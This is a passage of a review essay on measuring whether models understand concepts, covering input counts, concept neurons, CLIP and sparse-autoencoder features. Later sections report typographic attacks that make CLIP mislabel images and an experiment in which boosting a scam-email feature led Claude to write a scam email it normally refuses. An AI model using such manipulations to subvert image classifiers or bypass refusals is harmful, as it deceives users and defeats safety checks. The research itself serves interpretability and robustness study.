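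The obvious next step is to run PhysiCo on current models, but a high score on the original items would now be hard to interpret. Shunchi Zhang, one of the researchers, started a public repository for them, *PhysiCo* (2024), in December 2024, so newer models may have trained on the items and their answers. New drawings would easily avoid this problem. A tester could show each one as a picture and as numbers, and include a task that requires reading the grid but no physics, such as saying which cells changed. If a model read the grids correctly and still couldn't tell gravity from buoyancy, the charge of parroting would be much harder to answer. If it named gravity from a definition, a photograph, a picture of a grid and rows of numbers, a sceptic would have to explain how memorised text led to the same answer from four different kinds of input.

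## Counting the different inputs that lead to one response

If reaching the same answer from words, pictures and numbers is evidence of understanding, one could measure understanding by counting the different inputs that lead to that answer. By this measure, called the input count, a system understands a concept better when more inputs for it lead to the same internal pattern or output.

The input count reverses the circumlocution test. The model starts with words other than the concept's name, or with pictures or sounds, and has to arrive at the concept, as a guesser does in Taboo.

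### Quillian's bank and the cat in the dark

The idea long predates language models. In *A Revised Design for an Understanding Machine*, Quillian (1962) asked how a translation program could tell whether "bank" meant the side of a river or a place that keeps money. A nearby word such as "loan", "salary" or "bribery" would help, but these words have no spelling in common and can appear anywhere in a sentence. They share only a reference to money. Quillian therefore proposed storing each piece of meaning in a "partly invariant" form, whatever else accompanies it, much as chemists write carbon as C in the formula of every compound.

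Quillian also thought that people recognise things by comparing them with a mental standard. Someone looking for sevens in a list of numbers sees a seven when a shape matches the standard "within a certain tolerance". Counting the inputs likewise requires a reference pattern and a permitted distance from it.

The more recent *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews what neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers mean by "representation". It describes a related view, that an internal state meaning "there is a cat" is more usable if it stays the same whether the system sees, feels or hears the cat. Other parts of the system can then learn from that state without dealing with the differences between fur and miaowing.

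But a state that ignores such differences has also lost information that may matter for another task. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is irrelevant if the rat is trying to find its way through, but not if it is looking for a place to climb out. So even before we consider mistakes, it isn't obvious that ignoring more differences is always better.

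### The input count as a formula

For internal patterns, the input count is

input count = number of inputs x in X for which d(h(x), r) ≤ ε

Here X is the set of inputs the tester tries for the concept, and h(x) is the model's internal pattern at a chosen layer while it processes x. The reference pattern r could be the average pattern for a few clear examples. The function d measures the distance between two patterns, and ε is the largest distance at which the tester treats them as the same. The formula is simpler for outputs, since the tester only counts the inputs that lead to the right word.

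The table gives invented distances for five umbrella inputs at two layers of one model.

| Input | Distance at a middle layer | Distance at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| "A folding canopy that keeps off the rain" | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| "What you put up when it starts to rain" | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| The French word *parapluie* | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| A photograph of an umbrella | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| "It turned inside out in the wind" | 0.35 | 0.60 |

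At the middle layer, the input count is 3 if ε is 0.2, 4 if it is 0.3 and 5 if it is 0.4. At the last layer, it is 0 for all three distances. That wouldn't show that the model lacks the concept of an umbrella, because the pattern near the output has to help predict the next token, and a French word and an English sentence usually continue differently.

The count also depends on X. A tester who left out the photograph and the sentence about the wind could get at most 3, and one who added ten definitions might get 13. Comparing two models is even harder, because a distance of 0.2 may be tiny in one network and large in another.

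Quillian's word "partly" points to another problem. "Loan" and "bribery" both involve money, but only bribery is a crime, so their complete patterns should differ. A tester who compares complete patterns would wrongly count that difference as a failure. It may be better to look for one feature, such as a direction for money, and count the inputs that activate it.

### Many descriptions, one word

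Several studies have in effect measured the output version of the input count. *On the Tip of the Tongue* did so with a reverse-dictionary task, in which a model reads a description and supplies the word. The researchers tested 15 open models on 1,854 objects. They showed each model some examples, each written as a description, an arrow and a word, then gave it a new description and an arrow. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected word or a listed synonym.

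The models needed only about 12 to 24 examples to reach their best performance, and lost little accuracy when the descriptions came from a different source. The 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 found the right word for 74% of 200 descriptions that people had written for an earlier study, compared with 43% for an older model trained specifically for this task.

When the researchers completely scrambled the order of the words in the descriptions, accuracy fell by only 18%, which gives the sceptic some support. The models could often find the right word from something like "wolf the domesticated a of descendant", which suggests that they relied heavily on which words occur together. It would be odd to count a scrambled description as more evidence that the model understands dogs, even though it is another input that leads to the same output. Many of the descriptions were dictionary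 definitions available online, so the models may also have memorised some of them.

The researchers also found that models that were better at the reverse dictionary tended to do better on tests of commonsense reasoning. This would support the input count if naming things from descriptions were part of what makes a model reason well, but model size could explain the connection instead. Larger models were much better at the reverse dictionary, and they tend to be better at most things.

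The results of this study also depended on where the model's internal pattern was measured. At the arrow, just before the model had to name the object, the pattern could be used to sort objects into categories such as animals and vehicles with about 90% accuracy. Sorting was less accurate with patterns from the end of the description, before the arrow, and with patterns from a task in which the model only had to repeat a word. A tester who measured the pattern one token too early could underestimate how well the model had grouped the descriptions.

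In *Do You Get the Hint?*, Gevers and Daelemans (2025) used inputs that are much less like dictionary definitions. In the board game Concept, one player conveys a word or phrase by marking some of 118 pictured clues, and the others guess it. For the Eiffel Tower, a player might mark "building" and "metal", and then "country" together with "blue", "white" and "red". Gevers and Daelemans took about 1,000 rounds in each of four languages from a website where people play the game, turned the clues into text and gave them to seven models.

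This design suits counting inputs because the same target can come up in several games, with different clues from different players. The most frequent target appeared nine times. However, the table shows the percentage of all rounds that a model solved, and the researchers don't report how many of the nine sets of clues led to the right answer.

| Language and method | Best model | Weakest model | People |
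|---|---|---|---|
| English, all clues at once | 34.7 | 27.5 | 91.8 |
| English, clues in stages | 30.5 | 20.8 | 91.8 |
| Spanish, all clues at once | 31.3 | 22.1 | 94.7 |
| Dutch, all clues at once | 23.6 | 13.5 | 94.0 |
| French, all clues at once | 21.3 | 14.4 | 94.0 |

People did better than the models, but by less than it first appears. When the models saw all the clues at once, they had ten guesses, while people could keep guessing. People solved only 63% of rounds within ten guesses, which is a fairer comparison with the best model's 35%. Even this comparison favors the models, because people made many of their guesses before they had seen all the clues.

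Gevers and Daelemans expected the models to do better when the clues arrived in stages, as they had for the original players. The models did worse, and the researchers conclude that models have trouble working out what the other player intends. Another likely reason is that the models had only as many guesses at each stage as the people had made, so they got very few guesses in rounds that people found easy. One clear weakness, though, was that the models often repeated a wrong answer even when the prompt listed it as wrong.

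We can't directly compare the two studies, because Concept includes film titles and sayings as well as objects, and none of the seven models is among the leading ones of 2026. Still, Llama 2 named 74% of things from ordinary descriptions in one attempt, while Llama 3.3, a larger and newer model, solved 35% of the English rounds of Concept in ten attempts. A model could easily name a thing from many different definitions but from few other kinds of clues.

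A broader version of the output approach drops the requirement that every input lead to the same response. *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes that a system understands something to the extent that it can combine inputs into outputs that a verifier judges appropriate. A model can then answer "umbrella" to one input and "take it, it's going to pour" to another. But someone has to decide what is appropriate, which is much harder than checking for one word.

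### Horses, zebras and false alarms

A more serious defect is that the input count ignores how a system responds to inputs for other concepts. Suppose that two systems each see ten inputs for "horse", such as photographs, descriptions and recordings of hooves, and ten inputs for zebras and donkeys. For comparison, a constant system gives the "horse" response to everything.

| System | "Horse" response to horse inputs | "Horse" response to zebra and donkey inputs | Hits minus false alarms |
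|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.1 |
| B | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.7 |
| Constant | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |

The raw count puts A ahead of B by 10 to 7, and no system can ever beat the constant one. This is absurd, since a stopped clock would then be an expert on whatever time it shows. The obvious repair is to subtract the false alarms:

corrected score = (share of inputs for the concept that get the response) − (share of other inputs that get it)

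By this score, B is far better than A, and the constant system scores zero. The correction also reflects how much a listener can rely on a "horse" response. If horses and other animals are equally common, A's "horse" responses are right only 10 times out of 19, while B's are always right, at least in this small sample.

The correction also has a weakness, because its result depends on which other inputs the tester chooses. With teapots and bicycles instead of zebras and donkeys, A would probably have had no false alarms and would have beaten B by 1.0 to 0.7. The most informative inputs are for concepts that are easily confused with the one being tested.

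Whether a response is correct also depends on which concept the tester has in mind. Baker and colleagues discuss the way people see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose an area of the brain responded in the same way to faces and to outlets that resemble them. If we consider only the information the response carries, "a face or something like one", it is correct in both cases. If we assume that the area's function is to detect other people, responding to an outlet is a mistake. Similarly, A may have a good concept of the horse family, which includes zebras and donkeys. If that is the concept being tested, A responds correctly to 19 of the 20 inputs and B to only 7.

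Subtracting the two shares treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which they often aren't. Baker and colleagues mention an animal that has to notice predators. Running when there is no predator does it little harm, while failing to run from a real one could kill it, so a system with many false alarms may serve it better than an accurate one that sometimes misses. This is a reason to report hits and false alarms as well as the difference between them.

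False alarms also help in choosing the distance ε for internal patterns. A tester can set ε separately for each model so that all have the same false alarm rate, say 5%, and then compare their hits. The tester can also avoid choosing a distance by measuring how often a horse input lies closer to the reference pattern than a zebra input does. Suppose three horse inputs are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two zebra inputs are at 0.3 and 0.5. The horse is closer in five of the six possible pairs, so the score is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. If the pattern were the same for every input, every pair would tie, and the score would be 50% because a tie counts as half.

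### A thousand rewordings of one sentence

Suppose a tester uses a computer to write 1,000 versions of the sentence "A horse is a large animal that people ride", replacing "large" with "big", "people" with "humans" and so on. A model that gets them all right has an input count of 1,000. Another model that recognises a horse from a photograph, a recording, a riddle, a skeleton and a line of poetry has a count of 5. Hardly anyone would say the first model understands horses better.

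The trouble is that success with one rewording makes success with the next almost certain. A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent inputs that a set of similar ones is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of inputs and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on any two of them. A tester could estimate ρ by repeating the exercise for many concepts. If ρ is 0.9, the 1,000 rewordings count as about 1.1 independent inputs. Even if ρ is 0.1, they count as about 10.

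Rewordings can still be useful. If a model recognises a horse in one version of the sentence but not in another, it has probably learned the wording rather than the content. A tester should try some rewordings but treat them all as one kind of input, so that the count rises only when the model succeeds with a new kind, such as pictures or riddles.

We could go further and stop trying to measure understanding with a single number. The forum essay *Understanding is translation* suggests replacing the question of whether someone understands X with whether they can translate between X and some particular Y. A programmer may know exactly what a loop does at every step and still not know that the simplest way to turn it into machine code needs two jump instructions. A self-taught singer can sing the notes they hear but may be unable to write them down. If one person is good at reading emotions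 from faces and another is good at drawing faces, there is, according to the essay, "no answer, or many answers" to the question of who understands faces better.

A critic in the comments thought this took a useful insight much too far. The critic argued that a highly trained singer surely understands music, even if they can't play the guitar. The critic also imagined someone who has a picture of a finished jigsaw puzzle but can't explain over the phone how to put the pieces together. That person has all the information about the puzzle, so it seems wrong to say they don't understand it.

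According to the essay, the question "do they understand X?" has a collection of answers for different translations rather than a single yes, no or number, and those answers can be surprisingly independent of one another. As for the puzzle, people who try to explain something often find they had noticed less than they thought. For example, someone who isn't an artist may feel they see everything about a face but not know how much of the head is above the eyes.

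That reply is more convincing about faces than about puzzles, but the practical advice applies well to language models. In the PhysiCo study of physical concepts, GPT-4o named the right concept for about 94% of the photographs and about half of the pictures of grids. If a tester used 100 of each, the model's overall score would be about 73%. With 900 photographs and 100 grids, it would be about 90%. Neither overall score adds any information to the two separate scores, and a reader who saw only an overall score wouldn't know that the model has trouble with grids.

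The essay also gives a reason to be careful about counting translations as different inputs. A bilingual person can translate a Japanese sentence containing the word for "integral" into English without knowing what an integral is. Likewise, a model that gives the same response to "horse", *cheval* and *Pferd* may have learned only that these words are equivalent.

### A lookup table with the same answers

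Even a perfect corrected score may not show understanding. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that appears intelligent only because it contains an enormous table of inputs and the right output for each. This machine, which philosophers call a Blockhead, could have 1,000 different rows for horses that all end in "horse", and as many for zebras that all end in "zebra". It would get a perfect corrected score, but most people would say it understands nothing.

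A commenter on *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?* thought that GPT-2 was more like a compressed lookup table than a program that works out answers. Another replied that they would happily accept a mixture of lookup tables and word statistics, as long as it behaved like an intelligent person.

One answer to the objection is that no such table could exist. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 20 words. If one in a trillion trillion of them were a sensible description, that would still leave 10³⁶ descriptions, far more than anyone could store. But a tester tries only a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, and a table that contained those would pass. This is another reason to use newly written inputs, which a table made in advance is unlikely to include.

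Another answer is to consider how much a system has to store. Suppose a tester combines 1,000 descriptions of horses with 100 questions, such as whether one can ride the animal or whether it lays eggs. A plain table with a row for every combination needs 100,000 rows. A two-step table needs 1,100 rows, with 1,000 to get from the descriptions to "horse" and 100 to get from "horse" and a question to an answer.

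Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, express this kind of saving with a formula from information theory:

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

L(D) is the space needed to store the data as they are, L(M) the space needed to store a model of the data, and L(D|M) the space needed to store whatever the model doesn't predict. If the left side is smaller, the model has compressed the data. In the example, 1,100 rows replace 100,000, and nothing else needs to be stored.

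Queloz and Beckmann don't think compression is the same as understanding. They point out that rewriting the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets in shorthand would shrink them without explaining anything, whereas Kepler shrank them by finding the laws the planets follow. They think understanding is having a model of how the parts of a subject depend on each other, and they call compression its "shadow". The two-step table fits this description fairly well in one respect, since everything about horses passes through one entry. But like LOOK-UP, the program with the table of falling objects, it can't handle a case that isn't in the table.

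### Does looking inside settle the matter?

If the important difference is how a system gets from many inputs to one answer, its internal activity is worth examining. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a language model has a basic kind of understanding when it forms a feature that connects the different ways a thing can appear. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. It became active when text in several languages named or described the bridge, and when the input was a picture of it.

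A feature that responds to every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't necessarily stand for that bridge, since it might stand for bridges in general or for famous landmarks. So researchers also checked that it was most active only when the bridge was present, which amounts to counting false alarms. Because a feature could respond to the bridge without having any effect on the model, they also set the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When then asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

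Unlike a count, that last test can help show whether a model uses the information it contains. Baker and colleagues distinguish between information that is present in a system in a usable form and information that the system does use. *On the Tip of the Tongue* describes simple programs trained to read properties such as "lives under water" from models' internal patterns. These programs worked very well, but this shows only that the information was available to the programs. The models themselves may not have used it.

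In the horse example, a tester could suppress the pattern inside the model that the photographs, riddles and recordings all produce. If the model then stopped saying "horse" for every kind of input but could still name cows, its answers would depend on something shared, unlike those in a lookup table, where changing one row leaves the others as they were. The tester would also have to check that the model could no longer say whether people ride the animal. Otherwise the suppressed pattern might only be the instruction to produce the word "horse".

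But Beckmann and Queloz also explain why the results of such tests may not be clear-cut. A language model often reaches one answer through several mechanisms at once. When Claude 3.5 completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" raised the probability of sports in general, including football. The name "Michael Jordan" separately raised the probability of basketball and lowered that of other sports, and the two effects together produced "basketball". Two inputs can therefore lead to the same word while relying to very different degrees on knowledge of the person and on the rest of the sentence.

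Unreliable mechanisms in a model can also override sound ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe research which found that a model had a mechanism for detecting whether an argument was logically valid, but that mechanisms responding to how plausible the statements sounded could override it. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that began "All apples are vegetations". A low input count here would underestimate what the model has learned. A high count could overestimate it if a collection of shortcuts happened to cover every input the tester tried. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success doesn't show whether a model is relying on a sound mechanism or a collection of shortcuts.

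One experiment they report suggests a way to find out. Researchers removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs and kept those that mattered for many. The model became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason and to answer questions about a text it was given. A tester could count the different inputs that lead to one response before and after removing such parts. If the count fell sharply, the model had probably stored its answers more or less one by one. A small drop would be hard to explain if the model were using a lookup table.

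Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, reject this approach. They hold that a concept has no meaning beyond its practical consequences, so if all the evidence from a system's behaviour suggests that it understands, we should accept that it does. This position is reasonable for a complete table, which would never give a wrong answer, but real tests are never complete. As Queloz and Beckmann point out, two people can have the same record so far and still differ in ways that matter for new cases. Knowing what goes on inside a model is useful partly because it helps predict behaviour that nobody has tested yet.

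### How many inputs justify a verdict?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham also worked out how much testing it would take to judge understanding from behaviour alone. They define a subject as a set of questions, with a probability of asking each one and a way of scoring the answers from 0 to 1. A system understands the subject if its average score reaches a passing grade, for example 0.7, and it almost never gives a "ridiculous" answer, one that scores 0. They suggest that the chance of a ridiculous answer should be below something like 1 in 1,000. "I don't know" may score well or badly, depending on the question.

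The second condition is much harder to check. If a system gives ridiculous answers at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent questions is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table shows this rate and the range in which the true average score probably lies if the system scored 0.9 on the test.

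| Questions asked | Likely range for an observed average of 0.9 | Highest plausible rate after no ridiculous answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 to 1.00 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.81 to 0.96 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.03% |

System B never mistook a zebra or donkey for a horse in ten attempts, but it might still do so about a quarter of the time. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest as a rule of thumb that 1,000 questions are often enough to estimate the average score, and 10,000 to check for ridiculous answers. If a person judges each answer for $10, the larger test costs $100,000, and the tester has to pay again whenever the developer retrains the model.

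These numbers apply only if the tester draws the questions independently from the whole subject. Leyton-Brown and Shoham say that the subject should include natural rewordings of each question, so that a system can't pass by learning one wording. But 10,000 rewordings of a sentence about horses would give no evidence about photographs, however narrow the range in the table. The calculation takes the choice of questions as given, and that choice also caused most of the problems with the input count.

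They propose using explanations to reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose that half of the questions are about multiplication, and a system shows the exact procedure it uses to multiply. If the procedure is correct, the tester can skip that half and use all the questions on the rest. Each question is then worth about four of the original ones for estimating the average score. The explanation has to be something definite, such as code or a lookup table, because language models can produce convincing but worthless explanations.

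The saving depends on the assumptions that the system really uses the procedure it gives and that it does so every time. Leyton-Brown and Shoham call both assumptions optimistic. For multiplication, a tester can ensure that they hold by running the code. For concepts like the haiku or the sunk cost fallacy, a tester who accepted a correct definition instead of asking further questions would have missed all the mistakes that Mancoridis and colleagues found.

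## One internal pattern for words, pictures and sums

Researchers can record a system's internal activity and check whether different inputs produce the same pattern, which avoids relying on the system's own explanations. Neuroscientists did this with people well before anyone tried it with language models.

### Neurons that respond to one person

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded neurons in eight people with severe epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could find where their seizures began. In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made a neuron fire, and in a later session they showed the patient three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing. The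 patients only had to press a key to say whether each picture contained a face.

The electrodes picked up 993 units, each either one neuron or a few that the researchers couldn't tell apart. Of these, 132 responded clearly to at least one picture, and on average those 132 responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. One neuron fired at all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and weakly or not at all at the other 80 pictures, including some of her with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron fired at photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not at pictures of other people dressed as Catwoman.

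Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured selectivity with the same kind of score as in the horse and zebra example, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Aniston neuron scored 1.00 and the Berry neuron 0.99. By this measure, 51 of the 132 responsive units reliably picked out a particular person, building, animal or object. The median score for those 51 was 0.94.

Only eight of the 132 units responded both to pictures of a person or thing and to the written name, although the researchers showed names in most sessions. The Halle Berry neuron was therefore unusual even among the selective units.

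One recording shows why it can be hard to say what counts as a false alarm. A unit in one patient responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and pictures of the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response to the temple matched what the patient thought the building was, though not what it actually was.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each neuron stands for only one thing. Some units responded to two people, and the researchers found more responses than we would expect if each neuron responded to only one thing. Suppose a person knows 10,000 people and things, and each neuron responds to just one of them. A set of 94 pictures would then include the right one for fewer than 1% of neurons, or about nine of the 993 recorded. The researchers found 132 that responded, partly because they chose some pictures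 to suit the patient's interests, but probably also because each neuron responds to several things.

Later work extended the findings to speech. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a follow-up study in which a neuron responded to pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. The neuron also responded, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg.

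Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. They found 314 that responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to the written name. The patients then learned a story made up of these pictures and recalled it. In two of the three brain regions, concept cells fired more when the patient was recalling the cell's preferred item, in the five seconds before its picture appeared. So a concept cell can become active without a picture or word to trigger it. But the patients were about to name the item aloud, so we can't tell from this result whether the cell's activity reflected the concept or preparation to say the word, and a similar question comes up with language models.

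### A Spider-Man neuron in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, has one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained the two networks on captioned pictures from the internet to produce matching patterns for a picture and its caption. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined individual artificial neurons in the image network. Each neuron is one number in the list that makes up the network's internal pattern.

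One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, a picture of the word "spider", and the superhero Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing. It clearly resembles the Halle Berry neuron, but spiders and Spider-Man are different concepts, so if we test the neuron for the concept of Spider-Man, its responses to photographs of garden spiders are false alarms.

The researchers checked 50 neurons and found that 76% had a single theme that a person could recognise. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things. CLIP had no dedicated neuron for most of the people it could recognise, and represented them with a combination of neurons.

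Even a neuron devoted to one person responded to people connected with them. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activated a "Donald Trump" neuron to different degrees. More than 90% of the images with the strongest activation were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Counting only very strong responses as detections of Trump would therefore produce few false alarms, but counting weak ones would produce many. The researchers point out that this kind of analysis doesn't measure how many images of Trump the neuron misses.

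Goh and colleagues were wary of the name "concept neurons" because they thought it would encourage people to read too much into the neurons. They preferred to compare them to topics. A "morning" neuron that also responds to pictures of breakfast makes more sense as a topic than as a definition of morning.

### A chihuahua labelled "pizza"

If a neuron responds to both a thing and its written name, the written name can mislead the model. Goh and colleagues wrote the word "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua. CLIP's probability for the label "pizza" rose to 83.7%, while its probability for "chihuahua", previously the most likely label, fell from 17.5% to 1.5%.

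They tested such typographic attacks on 1,000 photographs. CLIP had labelled about three quarters of them correctly before the writing was added. Writing "trash" over a picture made CLIP choose "waste container" 95.4% of the time. The string "$$$" made it choose "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time, because a neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to dollar signs. In each case, the writing changed only 7% or 8% of the picture.

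This is a problem for the input count, on which a system scores higher if it responds the same way to a word and a picture. CLIP scored higher for responding to the written word "pizza" as it does to a picture of a pizza, but the same ability made it mislabel a dog. To catch this problem, a tester has to include inputs that contain two concepts and ask about one of them.

The mistake doesn't show that CLIP failed to detect the dog, though. The photograph contains both a dog and the word "pizza", and CLIP had to pick one label for it. People also have trouble when words and images conflict. In the Stroop test, they take longer to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. Goh and colleagues note that people can slow down to avoid mistakes, but CLIP can't.

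*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about what CLIP's image network retains. Its 1,162 photographs each show an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". Models had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the word covered and with it visible.

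| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP model | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| Larger CLIP model | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| LLaVA, 7 billion weights | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA, 34 billion weights | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Both CLIP models usually chose the word. LLaVA, a language model, receives its images through the larger CLIP model's image network, yet its 34-billion-weight version was right 85% of the time. The image network's activity must still have contained information about the object, since LLaVA had no other way to see the picture. The larger language model was apparently better at working out which part of that information the question was about. By 2025, the attack had little effect on GPT-4o.

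### No neuron for San Francisco

A network can also represent a concept without having a single neuron for it. OpenAI reported that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood it showed. But the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron, and CLIP didn't seem to combine simpler neurons such as "California" and "city" either. They suspected that the information was in a direction in the network's activations or some more complicated arrangement. An input count based only on single neurons would therefore give CLIP zero for San Francisco, even though CLIP can often recognise the city.

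A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons, for example 0.4 times the first minus 0.2 times the second, and so on. The combination can respond selectively to San Francisco even if every neuron in it also responds to many other things.

Anthropic's researchers searched for directions of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used sparse autoencoders, as the Italian Taboo study did with Gemma, to approximate Claude's activity at its middle layer as a sum of features:

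activity ≈ b + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is how active that feature is (zero or more). Training penalises errors in the sum. It also penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The sums captured at least 65% of the variation in Claude's activity, so they may have left out up to 35%.

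This time Anthropic found a feature for San Francisco, which it described as one of many that respond to pictures of a thing and to its name or description in different languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to languages including Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Vietnamese and Russian. The responses to pictures are especially useful evidence because Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoders only on text, so they hadn't selected the features for responding to pictures.

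Like the Trump neuron, the bridge feature is precise only when it is very active. Templeton and colleagues found that it also responded weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest examples, because this feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. That can be true even though the strongest activations are precise, if weak ones are much more common. This affects the input count, because a tester who treats any activity as a match would include a lot of text about other things.

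### Correlation and intervention

All the evidence from the brain recordings is correlational. A neuron fired when Halle Berry appeared, but nobody switched it off to see whether the patient could still recognise her. A pattern can accompany a concept without helping to produce any behaviour.

In an intervention, researchers keep the input the same, change the internal pattern and observe whether the output changes. If it does, something in the pattern affects the output. For example, Anthropic found a feature that is active when Claude reads scam emails and can also affect what it writes. Claude normally refuses to write a scam email, but it wrote one when researchers made the feature active enough.

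Strong interventions can mislead. When researchers set a feature far above its normal range, as they did when Claude called itself the Golden Gate Bridge, they put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Such an experiment shows that the feature can influence the output, but not how much it normally does. A gentler method is to record the network's activity on one normal input and copy part of it into the network as it processes another, so that the replacement is at least a pattern the model produces in use.

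### Comparing two networks by their neighbours

Comparing separate networks is harder because the positions in their lists of numbers don't correspond. The tenth number in a vision model might respond to fur, and the tenth in a language model to the past tense. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares which items each network represents similarly.

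They used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each picture, they found the k other pictures with the most similar patterns in the vision model, and for its caption, the k most similar captions in the language model. They then calculated how many of these neighbours matched:

alignment = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

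Suppose k is 2 and the item is an umbrella. The vision model's nearest pictures might be a parasol and a tent, which have similar shapes, while the language model's nearest captions describe a parasol and a raincoat. The two sets share one neighbour out of two, so the umbrella contributes 0.5 to the average.

The better a language or vision model was, the more neighbours it had in common with models of the other kind. The researchers also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that the ones that performed well on many tasks were more alike than the ones that performed badly. They propose that networks trained on different data are converging on the same statistical model of the world. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and text are different shadows of the same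 objects.

Huh and colleagues offer several reasons to expect this. Fewer internal patterns will work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best pattern, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which certain kinds of training make the similarity between two things a and b approximately equal to

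log (probability of a near b ÷ probability of a overall)

plus a constant. If raincoats appear in 2% of all scenes but in 20% of scenes with umbrellas, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. If every scene had exactly one picture and one description, raincoats would appear near umbrellas equally often in both, and a network trained on either would learn the same similarities.

Even if a model has learned only which words occur together, as the sceptic says, this argument implies that in the idealised world those statistics contain the same structure that a network could learn by looking. The colour example that Piantadosi and Hill cited fits this argument, because Huh and colleagues got roughly the same arrangement of colours from language models as from how often colours occur together in photographs.

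Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the strict version of their argument requires pictures and text to contain the same information, and that in practice the two differ. No description fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions produced better alignment, which fits the idea that missing information is part of the problem. They add that other fields, such as robotics, don't yet show the same convergence, and that systems built for narrow purposes may never converge. Researchers also tend to build AI systems that resemble people, which could itself make the systems alike.

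The main weakness of the evidence is that the alignment between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1. That may be well above chance. With 10 neighbours among 1,000 items, for example, two unrelated networks would share about 1% of them. But 0.16 still means about five in six neighbours were different, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the mismatch is noise or a real disagreement.

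Even a perfect score would only be a correlation between two networks. It wouldn't show that one model uses the same directions for words and pictures, because rotating all of a network's patterns together leaves every item's neighbours unchanged.

### The number 52, reached in four ways

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (October 2026) used interventions to compare patterns within a single model, Gemma 4, a Google model with 12 billion weights that accepts both text and images. The model can reach 52, for example, by adding 17 and 35 or by subtracting 39 from 91, and either sum can be presented as text or as an image. That gives four conditions: text addition, text subtraction, image addition and image subtraction. All the numbers were between 0 and 99, and the researchers used only sums that the model got right in both forms. They told it to output only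 the answer.

The researchers examined layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the model begins its answer. The activity there is a list of 3,840 numbers. For each condition, they searched for 22 directions that controlled the answer, by training the directions on pairs of sums. Suppose that one sum is 17 + 14, with the answer 31, and the other has the answer 52. They moved the activity of the first sum to match the second along the 22 directions and left everything else alone:

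new activity = old activity + R × (Rᵀ × activity for the other sum − Rᵀ × old activity)

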